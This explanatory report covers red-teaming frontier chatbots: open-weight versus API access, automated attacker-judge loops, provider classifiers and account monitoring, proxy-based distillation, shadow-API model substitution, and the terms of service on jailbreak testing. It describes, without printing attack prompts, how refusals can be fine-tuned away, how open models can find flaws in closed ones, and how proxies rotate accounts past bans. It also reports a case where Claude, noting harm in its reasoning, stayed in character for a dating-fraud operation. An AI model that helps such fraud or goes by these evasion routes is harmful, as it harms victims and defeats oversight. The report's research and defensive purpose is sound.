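# Open Weights and Closed APIs as Routes for Adversarial Testing of Frontier Chatbots

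## What is adversarial testing, and what do open weights and API access each give a tester?

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI model or its safeguards fail, to find and fix weaknesses. Much of it concerns chatbots, which are built on large language models that learn from enormous amounts of text how to answer written requests. Developers test their own models before release. Academics, government institutes and independent researchers also test them, and what these outside testers can do depends on how they access the model. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download once they are trained. Others keep their models closed, on servers they control or license, and outsiders use them through an app or an API, an interface that lets programs send requests and receive answers.

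Suppose an online bookshop runs a chatbot that discusses crime novels but must never reveal the murderer. The shop has several safeguards: it has trained the model to decline questions about who the murderer is, it uses a filter to scan replies for the murderer's name, it logs conversations, and it can close a customer's account. A customer who words a request so that the chatbot reveals the name anyway has found a jailbreak. Someone who tries several hundred requests, notes which ones worked and tells the shop is doing adversarial testing.

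Misuse research studies how people could use a model to cause harm, and how much the model would help them. A bookshop's chatbot that reveals a novel's ending, for example, helps very little, because anyone can turn to the last page. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

With real models, the worry is that they will help with weapons or cyberattacks. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, lists three main ways of evaluating those dangers: automated assessments, red teaming by experts, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. Zhang also cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who warned Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing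 tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Jailbreak testing has the same limit, because a tester who finds no jailbreak has shown only that the requests they tried failed.

### What a person who holds the weights can do

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored as files. The weights of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, take up about 1.56 terabytes in 96 pieces, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026).

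Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on any input, as often as their hardware allows, without having to show anyone else the requests. They can also study how the model works internally. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some of this research needs direct access to the parameters, which an API alone does not give. They can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen examples to change its behaviour, which can include removing its trained refusals. They can also keep a copy, which lets another laboratory repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

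Tse and colleagues write that after releasing a model's weights, a developer can no longer monitor how people deploy the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. Their framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself, so the admission is somewhat more credible. The developer also cannot undo the release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but that determined people can still find copies elsewhere.

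One limit on what the holder gets is that "open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's September 2026 survey included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A tester who gets a worrying answer from such a model therefore can't look up what it learned the answer from.

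The other limit is hardware. Mozilla's configuration for serving Kimi K3 lists 64 or more accelerator chips. Tom's Hardware gives a lower figure, from the makers of the vLLM software, of eight Nvidia GB300 processors. Many people who can download such a model therefore cannot run it. Tse and colleagues say that the cost of serving and fine-tuning the largest models concentrates the risk of malicious use among actors with resources. That cost also concentrates research on these models among well-resourced groups.

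### What an API user sees

The user of an API sends an input and gets an output. The provider handles everything in between, so a tester who receives a refusal often cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a separate check around it. According to Zhang, the developer keeps the ability to update safety filters, monitor use, revoke a user's access or shut the system down.

Each of those powers protects the public but also makes experiments harder to run. A jailbreak that worked in March may fail in April because the provider has fixed the flaw or replaced the model, and the tester may not learn which. The provider may also close the tester's account halfway through a study. With open weights, users can host the model privately, send no data to the provider, and build on a model that no provider can alter or switch off, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier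 cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026).

With API access, on the other hand, testers don't need a rack of processors, and they can examine the product the public uses, which is often more capable than any model they could download.

Many people use open-weight models on someone else's servers rather than running them locally, often through a gateway, a service that passes requests to many providers through one account. Tom's Hardware reports that, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on the gateway OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. A tester who works this way sees only what an API user sees, and the host can log the requests. The tester can still switch to another host that offers the same weights, or download them.

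### The levels in between

Access comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues divide it into seven levels, and the consequences for a tester follow from what each level permits.

| Level of access | What a user can do | Consequence for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; outsiders cannot interact with the model | Testing only by the developer's invitation |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application, such as a chat app | Can try requests by hand on the finished product |
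| API access | Send requests from code | Can send requests in bulk and record every reply |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model through the provider's service | Can study how further training changes behaviour, with the provider able to watch |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them | Can run, inspect, alter and copy the model unsupervised |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download all three under a limiting licence | Can also look for the origins of a behaviour in the training data |
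| Fully open | Use, change and share all three without restriction | Can also publish altered versions without licence limits |

A fine-tuning API lets an outsider make some changes to a closed model. But the provider keeps the weights, and can inspect the training examples and refuse to run the job.

Zhang concedes that a two-way split into open and closed is crude but defends it because the developer's position changes abruptly at one point on the scale. The developer can still withdraw access at levels up to the fine-tuning API, but not from the open-weight level onwards. Tse and colleagues observe that a company can open a closed model whenever it likes, but nobody can close it again.

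### Attacker, target and judge

Testing by hand is slow, so researchers automate it. An automated test usually has three roles. The attacker model writes the test inputs, and the target model, the one being tested, answers them. A judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model, decides whether each answer counts as a failure. In the bookshop, the attacker would draft questions about the novel, the shop's chatbot would reply, and the judge would check whether each reply revealed the murderer. Often the attacker receives the verdict and uses it to draft a new question, and the loop repeats until the tester's budget runs out.

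Testers usually report a success rate, which is the number of failures the judge found divided by the number of attempts. The judge's mistakes distort this rate, and when failures are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false flags than real failures. Suppose the chatbot gives the ending away in 20 replies out of 1,000, and the judge catches all 20 but also wrongly flags 3% of the other 980. The tester will count about 49 failures and report a rate of 4.9%, when the true rate is 2%.

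The same kind of model can fill all three roles, but testers often pair an open-weight attacker with a closed target. A commercial model may decline to write attacks, and its provider may treat repeated requests for them as abuse. An open-weight attacker runs on the tester's own machine, can learn from earlier rounds through fine-tuning, and stays the same from one experiment to the next. The target is closed because the most capable products are closed. Tse and colleagues list a similar benefit of openness: red teams can work with the same public tools that real adversaries might use, which makes the exercise more realistic.

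A tester can also use an open-weight model as a stand-in for a closed one. Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious actors may be able to study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, and that such flaws are harder to find through the closed model alone, where the provider has more control and monitoring. The method works only if the two models are similar enough to share the flaw.

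Using an open-weight model to attack a closed one also raises questions about sharing tools as well as access. The target's provider can set terms, monitor traffic and cut the tester off, but it has no such control over the attacker. If the tester has fine-tuned the attacker to be good at its job, they can keep the new weights private, share them with a few colleagues or publish them, which is as irreversible as publishing any other model.

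### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI published that estimate on May 29, 2026 in *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, which also includes an October 2025 estimate of around three months.

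The newest figures, from December 3, 2026, are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and the day its weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had been released. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release. Raschka found that several flagship open models released since 2024 had launched roughly two to six months behind, and he adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

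Other measurements show a wider gap. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions stay secret, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four months gives roughly CAISI's figure, though that may be a coincidence. The post also notes that private benchmarks can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often reach open models through outside hosts, and a host that serves a model badly makes it look weaker than it is.

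Cyber skills, which matter a great deal to misuse research, show a similar spread. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 narrow cyber tasks and found the open ones four to five months behind, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations. The Decoder reports that the gap was about seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks, although AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer scenarios. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts the top open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, level with closed models from six to seven months earlier.

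A four-month gap is a fair working figure for general ability on public tests, but it could easily be eight months on harder or less familiar ones. This figure applies only if the tester can run the best open model. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Tom's Hardware calls this a larger gap than the advertised four months.

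A short gap between open-weight and closed models means that a tester with enough hardware can use a model that nobody can take away to study abilities close to those of current commercial products. Testers still need the API to study the newest abilities and the safeguards that exist only on the provider's servers.

A published attack program may grow stronger without further work by its author, because a better open model makes a better attacker and users can swap in newer weights. But the short gap between open and closed models also limits what someone gains by jailbreaking a closed model to get dangerous help. The gain is roughly whatever that model can do that no downloadable model yet can, and Epoch estimates that this advantage lasts about four months.

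## How does a request reach a commercial model, and what checks does it pass?

A request to a closed model always passes through at least one company that can read it, and often through two or three. Suppose a tester wants to find out whether Claude, Anthropic's family of models, will write a fake bank email that tricks people into revealing their passwords. The tester can send the same request to Claude by four paths, which differ in the account used and in which companies can read or stop the request.

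| Path | Whose account reaches the model | Who can read the request | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The tester's, with the developer | The developer | The developer |
| Cloud reseller | The tester's, with the cloud company | The cloud company, and the developer as far as their agreement allows | Either company |
| Gateway | The gateway's; the tester has an account with the gateway | The gateway and the companies behind it | Any of them |
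| Unauthorised proxy | One the operator controls, often opened under a false name | The operator and the companies behind it | Any of them |

To use Anthropic's own API, a tester opens an account and receives a key, a long password that their program attaches to each request. This path is the easiest to study because only one company can change anything between the tester's program and the model.

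The cloud services Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud sell access to other companies' models. A tester who uses one of them has an account with the cloud company, which receives the request first and can apply its own checks. The developer's rules still apply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers.

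A gateway such as OpenRouter adds another company to the chain. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a way to check which model an API really serves. They used OpenRouter to reach Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon Bedrock and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Google. They fixed the host for each model and turned off fallback routing so that OpenRouter couldn't send requests elsewhere. If a tester leaves fallback on, the host may change during the day.

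An unauthorised proxy looks much like a gateway from the customer's side, but the model's provider never agreed to it. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes one that researchers at the identity-security company Okta examined. According to its operator, the service pooled cloud accounts with free trial credit and charged customers 5–15% of the official price. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users. Okta warns that the operator of such a service can see all prompts, could leak or sell them, and may deliver a cheaper model than the one advertised. Misuse researchers who used one would therefore be giving a stranger a log of their most sensitive requests, and the answers they received might come from the wrong model.

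### The checks, in order

Providers first check who the customer is and where they are, before the model receives any text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that the company does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's API is also closed to direct access from China, Russia and Iran.

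An identity check covers the account holder, who may not be the person writing the requests. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an account used to produce a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

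The request then goes to the input classifier, a separate program that scores it for signs of a prohibited subject. If the score is too high, the tester gets an error instead of an answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes blocks on individual requests for organisations with zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not keep their prompts and replies. A request that looks like suspicious cyber activity may return a dedicated error code, so the tester can tell that a check around the model stopped it.

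A request that passes the classifier reaches the model, which may itself refuse. That refusal arrives as ordinary text, with no code identifying its source.

The model can judge a request only from the conversation it is given. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a company in China had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating-app personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The operator's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude mentioned the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character.

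An output classifier then examines the reply. Many programs receive replies piece by piece as the model writes them, and OpenAI warns that in this mode its error can arrive partway through. Testers may be left with a partial answer, so they need to decide before the experiment whether that counts as a failure of the safeguards. Anthropic writes that triggering one of its real-time blocks does not by itself indicate a violation.

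A classifier can let potentially dangerous requests through because it was designed to catch a different kind. Anthropic built its biology classifier to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, and in two of its September cases researchers used Claude, largely unimpeded, to redesign venoms and toxins. The same work could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such fields, and that providers also need stored records and information about the account and the institution behind it.

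Later monitoring covers many requests together. Anthropic's February post gives a sample prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Anthropic lists the signs as massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content valuable for training a model. An automated red-teaming run shares the first two, so an honest tester is likely to attract attention.

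According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, staff investigate after a detection, try to work out who is responsible, and ban the accounts involved. For lesser problems, Anthropic may warn a customer or slow down their access. OpenAI's cyber system can temporarily revoke access once suspicious traffic passes a threshold. The revocation seems to last seven days, since OpenAI tells customers who need access back sooner to contact support.

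The penalty can affect one user or a whole organisation, depending on how the customer has set up its account. OpenAI asks organisations to attach a safety identifier, a code for each end user, to their requests. This lets OpenAI cut off only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. Without the identifier, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation, so a student's unannounced jailbreak test could stop a whole university department's work. The rules for biology and chemistry are harsher in one respect. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company cannot currently unblock an individual identifier once it has blocked it from GPT-5.

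OpenAI and Anthropic both relax some of these checks for users they have vetted.

### What intermediaries require, and what developers require of them

OpenRouter has its own *Red Teaming* policy, which forbids customers to red-team any model on the platform without prior approval. The policy defines red-teaming to include prompt injection, jailbreaking and any other attempt to make a model behave in ways that violate its terms of service. The company says it requires approval because most model and provider terms do not support such testing.

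An applicant emails OpenRouter a description of the research or use case, the models and providers they intend to test, the types of adversarial technique they plan to use, and the expected timeline. Approval generally takes five business days and is at OpenRouter's discretion. If OpenRouter approves the request, it can coordinate with the providers and keep the tester's account from being flagged.

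Testing without approval can lead to a ban by the provider, restrictions on particular models or a ban from the whole platform. A platform-wide ban is a severe penalty for a researcher who compares many models through one account. The policy also applies to open-weight models, although a tester who runs one locally needs no approval.

These checks still apply to testers who use zero data retention. OpenRouter explains that some safety classifiers run while the prompt is in memory on its way to the model, so they can flag it even if nobody stores it. Zero retention only covers what happens to the text afterwards, so customers who choose it for privacy should still assume that software examines their prompts in transit.

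Developers have begun to control the intermediaries too. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on November 20, 2026 requires anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, to get OpenAI's review and approval first. A business does not need this approval merely because its application uses an OpenAI model to power a feature, so the bookshop with the crime-novel chatbot would be exempt. The policy does not list approved intermediaries, so a tester has to ask the gateway's operator whether it has approval.

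Anthropic's policy prohibits reselling, proxying or otherwise providing access to Claude "through unauthorized means". The policy's two examples are services that route requests through consumer subscriptions and services that misrepresent the product or client in use.

### The fraud behind the tighter rules

Much of this tightening followed a dispute over distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, but the dispute is about companies that covertly distill a competitor's model on a large scale.

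In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories bought access from proxy services, which spread the traffic across Anthropic's own API and several cloud platforms and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

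By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic reported that seven laboratories in China had run campaigns since its February post. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

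Outsiders cannot check these attributions, which rest on Anthropic's own records. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories it accuses, and in its February post it cites the campaigns to defend export controls. The evidence for the proxy market is stronger, since Okta and academic researchers have documented it independently.

In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters had exploited those pathways most. This also affected honest testers, since academic red-teamers use the same pathways.

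Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, cites early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The methods mostly protect the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists a two-stage classifier, controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. A jailbreak tester whose requests resemble extraction attempts could therefore be charged for queries that get no reply.

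According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and says its system's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. The rate may well be higher for red-teamers, whose traffic differs from that of ordinary customers.

### How an intermediary can spoil a measurement

An intermediary can send a request to a different model from the one it advertises, switch versions partway through a study, or add its own instructions and filters. In a hypothetical example, a tester sends 1,000 prohibited requests through a gateway and receives answers to 80, an apparent success rate of 8%. Without the tester's knowledge, the gateway sent 250 of those requests to another version of the model, which answered 50. The intended version therefore answered 30 of 750, or 4%, half the rate the tester would publish.

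The apparent rate is a weighted average of the two versions' rates: 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%. The tester cannot recover the separate rates from the 8% alone, because many other combinations of rates and weights give the same result. They would need a reliable record of which version produced each reply.

An added filter usually lowers the measured rate of answered requests. Suppose, in another invented example, that a gateway's classifier blocks 200 of 1,000 requests and the model answers 40 of the remaining 800. A tester who counts every block as a refusal will report 4%, although the model answered 5% of the requests it received. Without the filter, the model might have answered less than 5% of the full set, because the filter probably removed the most blatant requests, which the model would have been more likely to refuse.

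Versions can change on official routes as well. OpenAI notes in its guidance for approved cyber projects that the model behind an alias, a general name that points to a specific version, can change and depends on the customer's approved access. Two laboratories using the same alias may therefore be testing different models.

In its September report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot served Claude to people who had asked for Moonshot's own model, Kimi, and collected the exchanges for training. If so, anyone red-teaming Kimi through the affected service may have been testing Claude's safeguards instead. Anthropic also found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their own users' conversations into Claude. Many of these conversations came through third-party routing services popular in the United States and Europe, so a tester's prompts may end up with a company the tester never chose to deal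 with.

### Checking which model answered

In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed Model Equality Testing, a method for detecting such swaps. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from a trusted reference and from the suspect service, then uses a statistical test to judge whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. Small differences in how often each reply appears should reveal a swapped model.

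*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later analysed several ways a provider might hide the swap. The provider might serve a quantised copy, whose weights are stored less precisely to save money. It might also mix genuine and substitute replies at random, or recognise benchmark questions and treat them differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that detects partial substitution more reliably than earlier methods; one example uses a small Google model and its quantised copy. The test needs a local copy of the genuine model, so it works only where the weights are open. For a closed model, the best available reference is the developer's own API.

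The most important audit for safety research is by Zhang and colleagues, who studied "shadow APIs". These services sell indirect access to closed models in regions where the developer does not, and they don't document where they send the requests. The definition excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its routing. Among papers accepted at two leading conferences in 2024, the researchers found 92 projects whose public code called a language-model API, and 21 of them used at least one shadow API. In a wider search, they found 17 such services in 187 papers. Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time of writing.

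The researchers then bought access to 24 endpoints, eight models from each of three popular services. They tested them with LLMmap, which identifies a model by sending it a set of chosen questions and comparing its replies with a database of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed the test, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On two services, the replies from the model advertised as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

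The figure of 45.83% depends on how often LLMmap wrongly flags a genuine service, and the evidence on that conflicts. Zhang and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 3% in a controlled test with known models. Fang and colleagues ran the tool on 16 genuine endpoints, and it wrongly flagged five. At that rate, seven or eight of 24 genuine endpoints would fail, which would explain most of the eleven failures. But LLMmap correctly identified all eight official models in the shadow API audit, and Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Several of the services probably did swap models, but the exact share is doubtful.

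Zhang and colleagues also measured behaviour directly, which avoids this problem. They sent harmful requests from two standard test sets to the official and shadow versions of three models, using four known jailbreak methods, and had a judge model score how harmful the replies were. Under one attack that disguises the text of a request, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on the first test set, while the three shadow versions scored about 0.67. Testing through a shadow API would therefore have made Google's model look considerably safer than it was. Under a different attack, GPT-5-mini scored higher at one shadow service (0.04) than through the official API (0.02), though so small a difference could easily be chance.

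LLMmap identified the model behind all three shadow versions as the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, but those versions scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, against 83.82% for the official API. A safety tester therefore cannot assume that a model with a matching fingerprint will behave like the official one. The gap might come from different settings, an extra filter, a poor connection to the real model, or a substitute model that LLMmap misidentified. The researchers could not establish the cause.

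Fang and colleagues propose a method that uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models get common facts right, and even a single model gives inconsistent answers about very obscure ones. In between are questions to which one model consistently gives the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models answer differently. The auditor asks the official model for candidate facts with numerical answers, keeps those the model answers consistently, and measures how often its answers to them still vary. The suspect service fails if its answers differ from the stored ones significantly more often than that.

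In trials on 16 endpoints, the method caught all 155 substitutions that a reseller might have had reason to make and raised no false alarms on genuine models. Once the researchers had prepared the questions, an audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. Partial substitution is harder to detect. With two rounds of questions, the method reached a 95% detection rate only when the service diverted 15–34% of requests to a budget model, or 22–55% to a model of similar class. It could therefore miss the diversion in the invented example above, which affects a quarter of requests.

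Fang and colleagues also audited real resellers, and their method flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. Chance alone should account for no more than one or two flags, although two of the seven were close to the threshold. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models. The worst, sold as Claude Opus 4.6, gave answers that differed from the stored ones 47.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% when the genuine model was tested against itself. Across seven platforms that sold Opus 4.6 at two price levels, the method flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one.

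Model Equality Testing did less well in these comparisons. It missed 18.67% of substitutions in Zhang and colleagues' controlled test. It also raised false alarms in 29 of 30 trials with genuine models when Fang and colleagues varied each request's role instructions, randomness setting and background documents. GateScope, the method from *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), raised no false alarms in 12 simpler trials. However, it uses a fixed set of questions, which a dishonest reseller could learn to recognise.

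A test that identifies a model should not be affected by added instructions, but a red-teamer may want a test that is. A hidden instruction can change how often a model refuses without changing which facts it knows, so a service could pass the knowledge test and still distort a jailbreak study. A tester can detect this by sending the same prompts through the gateway and the developer's own API on the same day, with permission for both, and comparing the refusal rates.

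## What do the terms of service allow a tester to do?

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts a contract that includes a usage policy, which lists what customers must not do with the company's models. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to attack their safeguards without permission. They differ more over whether a tester may use a model's replies to train another model.

OpenAI's usage policies apply to all its customers. Individuals who use ChatGPT and similar apps also accept the *Terms of Use* (2026), except in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, which have separate terms. Companies and API users instead accept the Services Agreement.

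Anthropic has one usage policy for everybody. Anthropic announced the current version on October 8, 2026, and it took effect on November 12, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a note for businesses by the law firm Marks & Clerk. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of the contract with individual users.

| Document | Version | Testing and safeguards | Training on outputs |
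|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | In force from November 20, 2026 | Bars "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | Bars helping to train alternatives to, or substitutes for, OpenAI's models or services |
| OpenAI, Services Agreement | May 2025 | Bars bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" | Bars developing competing models, with two exceptions |
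| OpenAI, Terms of Use | In force from January 1, 2026 | Bars bypassing safety mitigations, and also automated extraction of output | Bars developing competing models |
| Anthropic, usage policy | In force from November 12, 2026 | Bars bypassing guardrails, for example by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization" | Bars training any AI model without prior authorisation |

OpenAI's two bans on testing are older than the current policy. Both phrases appear in the October 2025 version, which Databricks, a cloud company, reproduces in its documentation. That version doesn't define them, and it lists them alongside weapons development and real-money gambling. The word "unsolicited" implies that customers may run tests OpenAI has asked for. Under the policy, OpenAI may also grant exceptions to specific partners, after considering who the partner is, what they propose to do and what safeguards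 they have. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

A customer with a negotiated contract may have different rights. Under the Services Agreement, the customer's order form, which lists what it is buying, overrides the usage policies where the two conflict, so a university could ask OpenAI to write permission for testing into its order form. Policy changes also don't apply to order forms that both sides signed before OpenAI gave notice of the change, except for services launched later. Two universities may therefore be working under different versions of the same policy.

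Anthropic's clause is more specific. It applies to people who "intentionally" bypass a guardrail, so someone who gets a harmful reply by accident during ordinary use has probably not broken it. Anthropic invites users to report such replies.

The new policy's ban on unauthorised jailbreaking still applies to testers. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reports that model testing remains permitted, which could mislead a tester because that assurance is about a separate new rule against "sustained and needless" cruelty towards Claude.

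Neither company gives researchers a general exemption. This was already the norm in April 2024, when *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman's survey of 30 developers' rules, cited a finding that none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption.

### Four activities and the clauses they touch

The least risky activity is benchmarking ordinary behaviour, such as giving a model 500 algebra problems and counting the correct answers. OpenAI expressly allows customers to use its models for research, evaluation and benchmarking, within the limits of its training clause. Anthropic's usage policy has no equivalent sentence, but nothing in it forbids asking ordinary questions and scoring the replies. However, a researcher who uses a script to collect answers from the ChatGPT app breaks the Terms of Use, which prohibit automated extraction even if every question is about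 algebra, but could run the same script through the API.

Measuring refusals is harder to classify. The tester asks directly for prohibited help and counts how often the model declines. OpenAI's policy could be read as allowing or banning this, because it allows model evaluation but bans unsolicited safety testing, and measuring refusals is both. The permission for evaluation appears in the part of the policy about training models, so it probably doesn't override a ban made elsewhere. A cautious tester would get approval before sending requests about weapons. Testing whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, such as how to kill a weed, seems much safer.

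Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether refusal tests are allowed. One of its examples of bypassing a guardrail is "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", which describes every item in a refusal test. But the clause requires an intention to bypass, and a tester who wants to know how often the guardrail works may have no such intention. Both readings are defensible, so a tester who would rather not depend on the lenient one needs authorisation.

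OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI does so in both its usage policies and its Services Agreement, and Anthropic specifically names jailbreaking and prompt injection (planting instructions in material that the model will read). Anthropic also forbids spreading activity over several accounts to avoid detection, so a tester who opens a second account after a block may commit a second breach.

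Anthropic makes an exception for security research, but only on computer systems that the researcher owns, has permission to test, or can test under a bug bounty or disclosure policy. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) gives finding vulnerabilities with the owner's consent as an example of work the company supports. The exception covers researchers who use Claude to test their own web servers, but those who attack Claude itself are testing Anthropic's system and need Anthropic's consent.

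Anthropic's policy also forbids using Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". A team that uses Claude as the attacker model to write jailbreaks for another company's chatbot could breach both companies' policies. This gives testers a contractual reason, besides the practical ones, to choose an open-weight attacker.

OpenAI's rule on training with outputs depends on what the new model is for, while Anthropic's does not. OpenAI's rule covers many kinds of help with training, including labels, scores, rankings, rewards and corrections, and it applies even to someone who does not train the resulting model. Anthropic's clause is a single line about using outputs "to train an AI model", with scraping and distillation as examples.

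Customers own the output they receive under OpenAI's Services Agreement, but owning a reply does not free them from the restrictions on its use. One of the agreement's two exceptions is useful to testers. OpenAI lets customers use output to develop models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they do not distribute those models or sell access to them. A judge model that sorts replies into refusals and answers should qualify. If the team wants to publish the judge so that others can check its results, it can no longer rely on the exception, and would have to argue that the judge does not compete with OpenAI at all. (The other exception covers customising models through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.)

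### A worked case: training an attacker on a closed model's replies

Suppose a university team wants to train an open-weight attacker model to write better test requests for a closed model. A judge on the team's own computer scores each reply 1 if the closed model complied and 0 if it refused, and this score is the reward. After each batch, the training program adjusts the attacker's weights so that the attacker writes more requests like those whose replies scored 1.

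The contracts treat this as two activities, attacking the closed model and training the attacker.

OpenAI and Anthropic each require the team to get permission before attacking their models. OpenAI requires it because the team is running a safety test and trying to get around safeguards, and Anthropic requires it because the team is deliberately jailbreaking Claude. Approval from the university's ethics board does not satisfy the contract, because only the company can grant this permission.

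Whether the team may train its attacker depends on which chatbot it targets. OpenAI's clause clearly covers this training, since the rewards come from the model's outputs, but it prohibits it only for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services". The attacker is built to write test requests, and few people would use it instead of ChatGPT. The training therefore probably falls outside both this ban and the similar ban on "competing" models in the Services Agreement. The argument would be weaker if the team also offered its attacker as a general assistant, or if OpenAI sold an automated red-teaming service that the attacker could replace.

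Anthropic's clause has no such limit. It covers training "an AI model" for any purpose, so it doesn't matter that the attacker does not compete with Claude. The team could argue that it trains only on ones and zeros, whereas scraping and distillation copy the text of replies. That argument has some merit, because Anthropic's clause, unlike OpenAI's, does not mention rewards or scores. But the replies determine every adjustment to the attacker's weights, and in ordinary English that is using outputs to train a model. The team should assume that it needs Anthropic's authorisation for the training as well as the attack, and that a permission that mentions only jailbreaking may not be enough.

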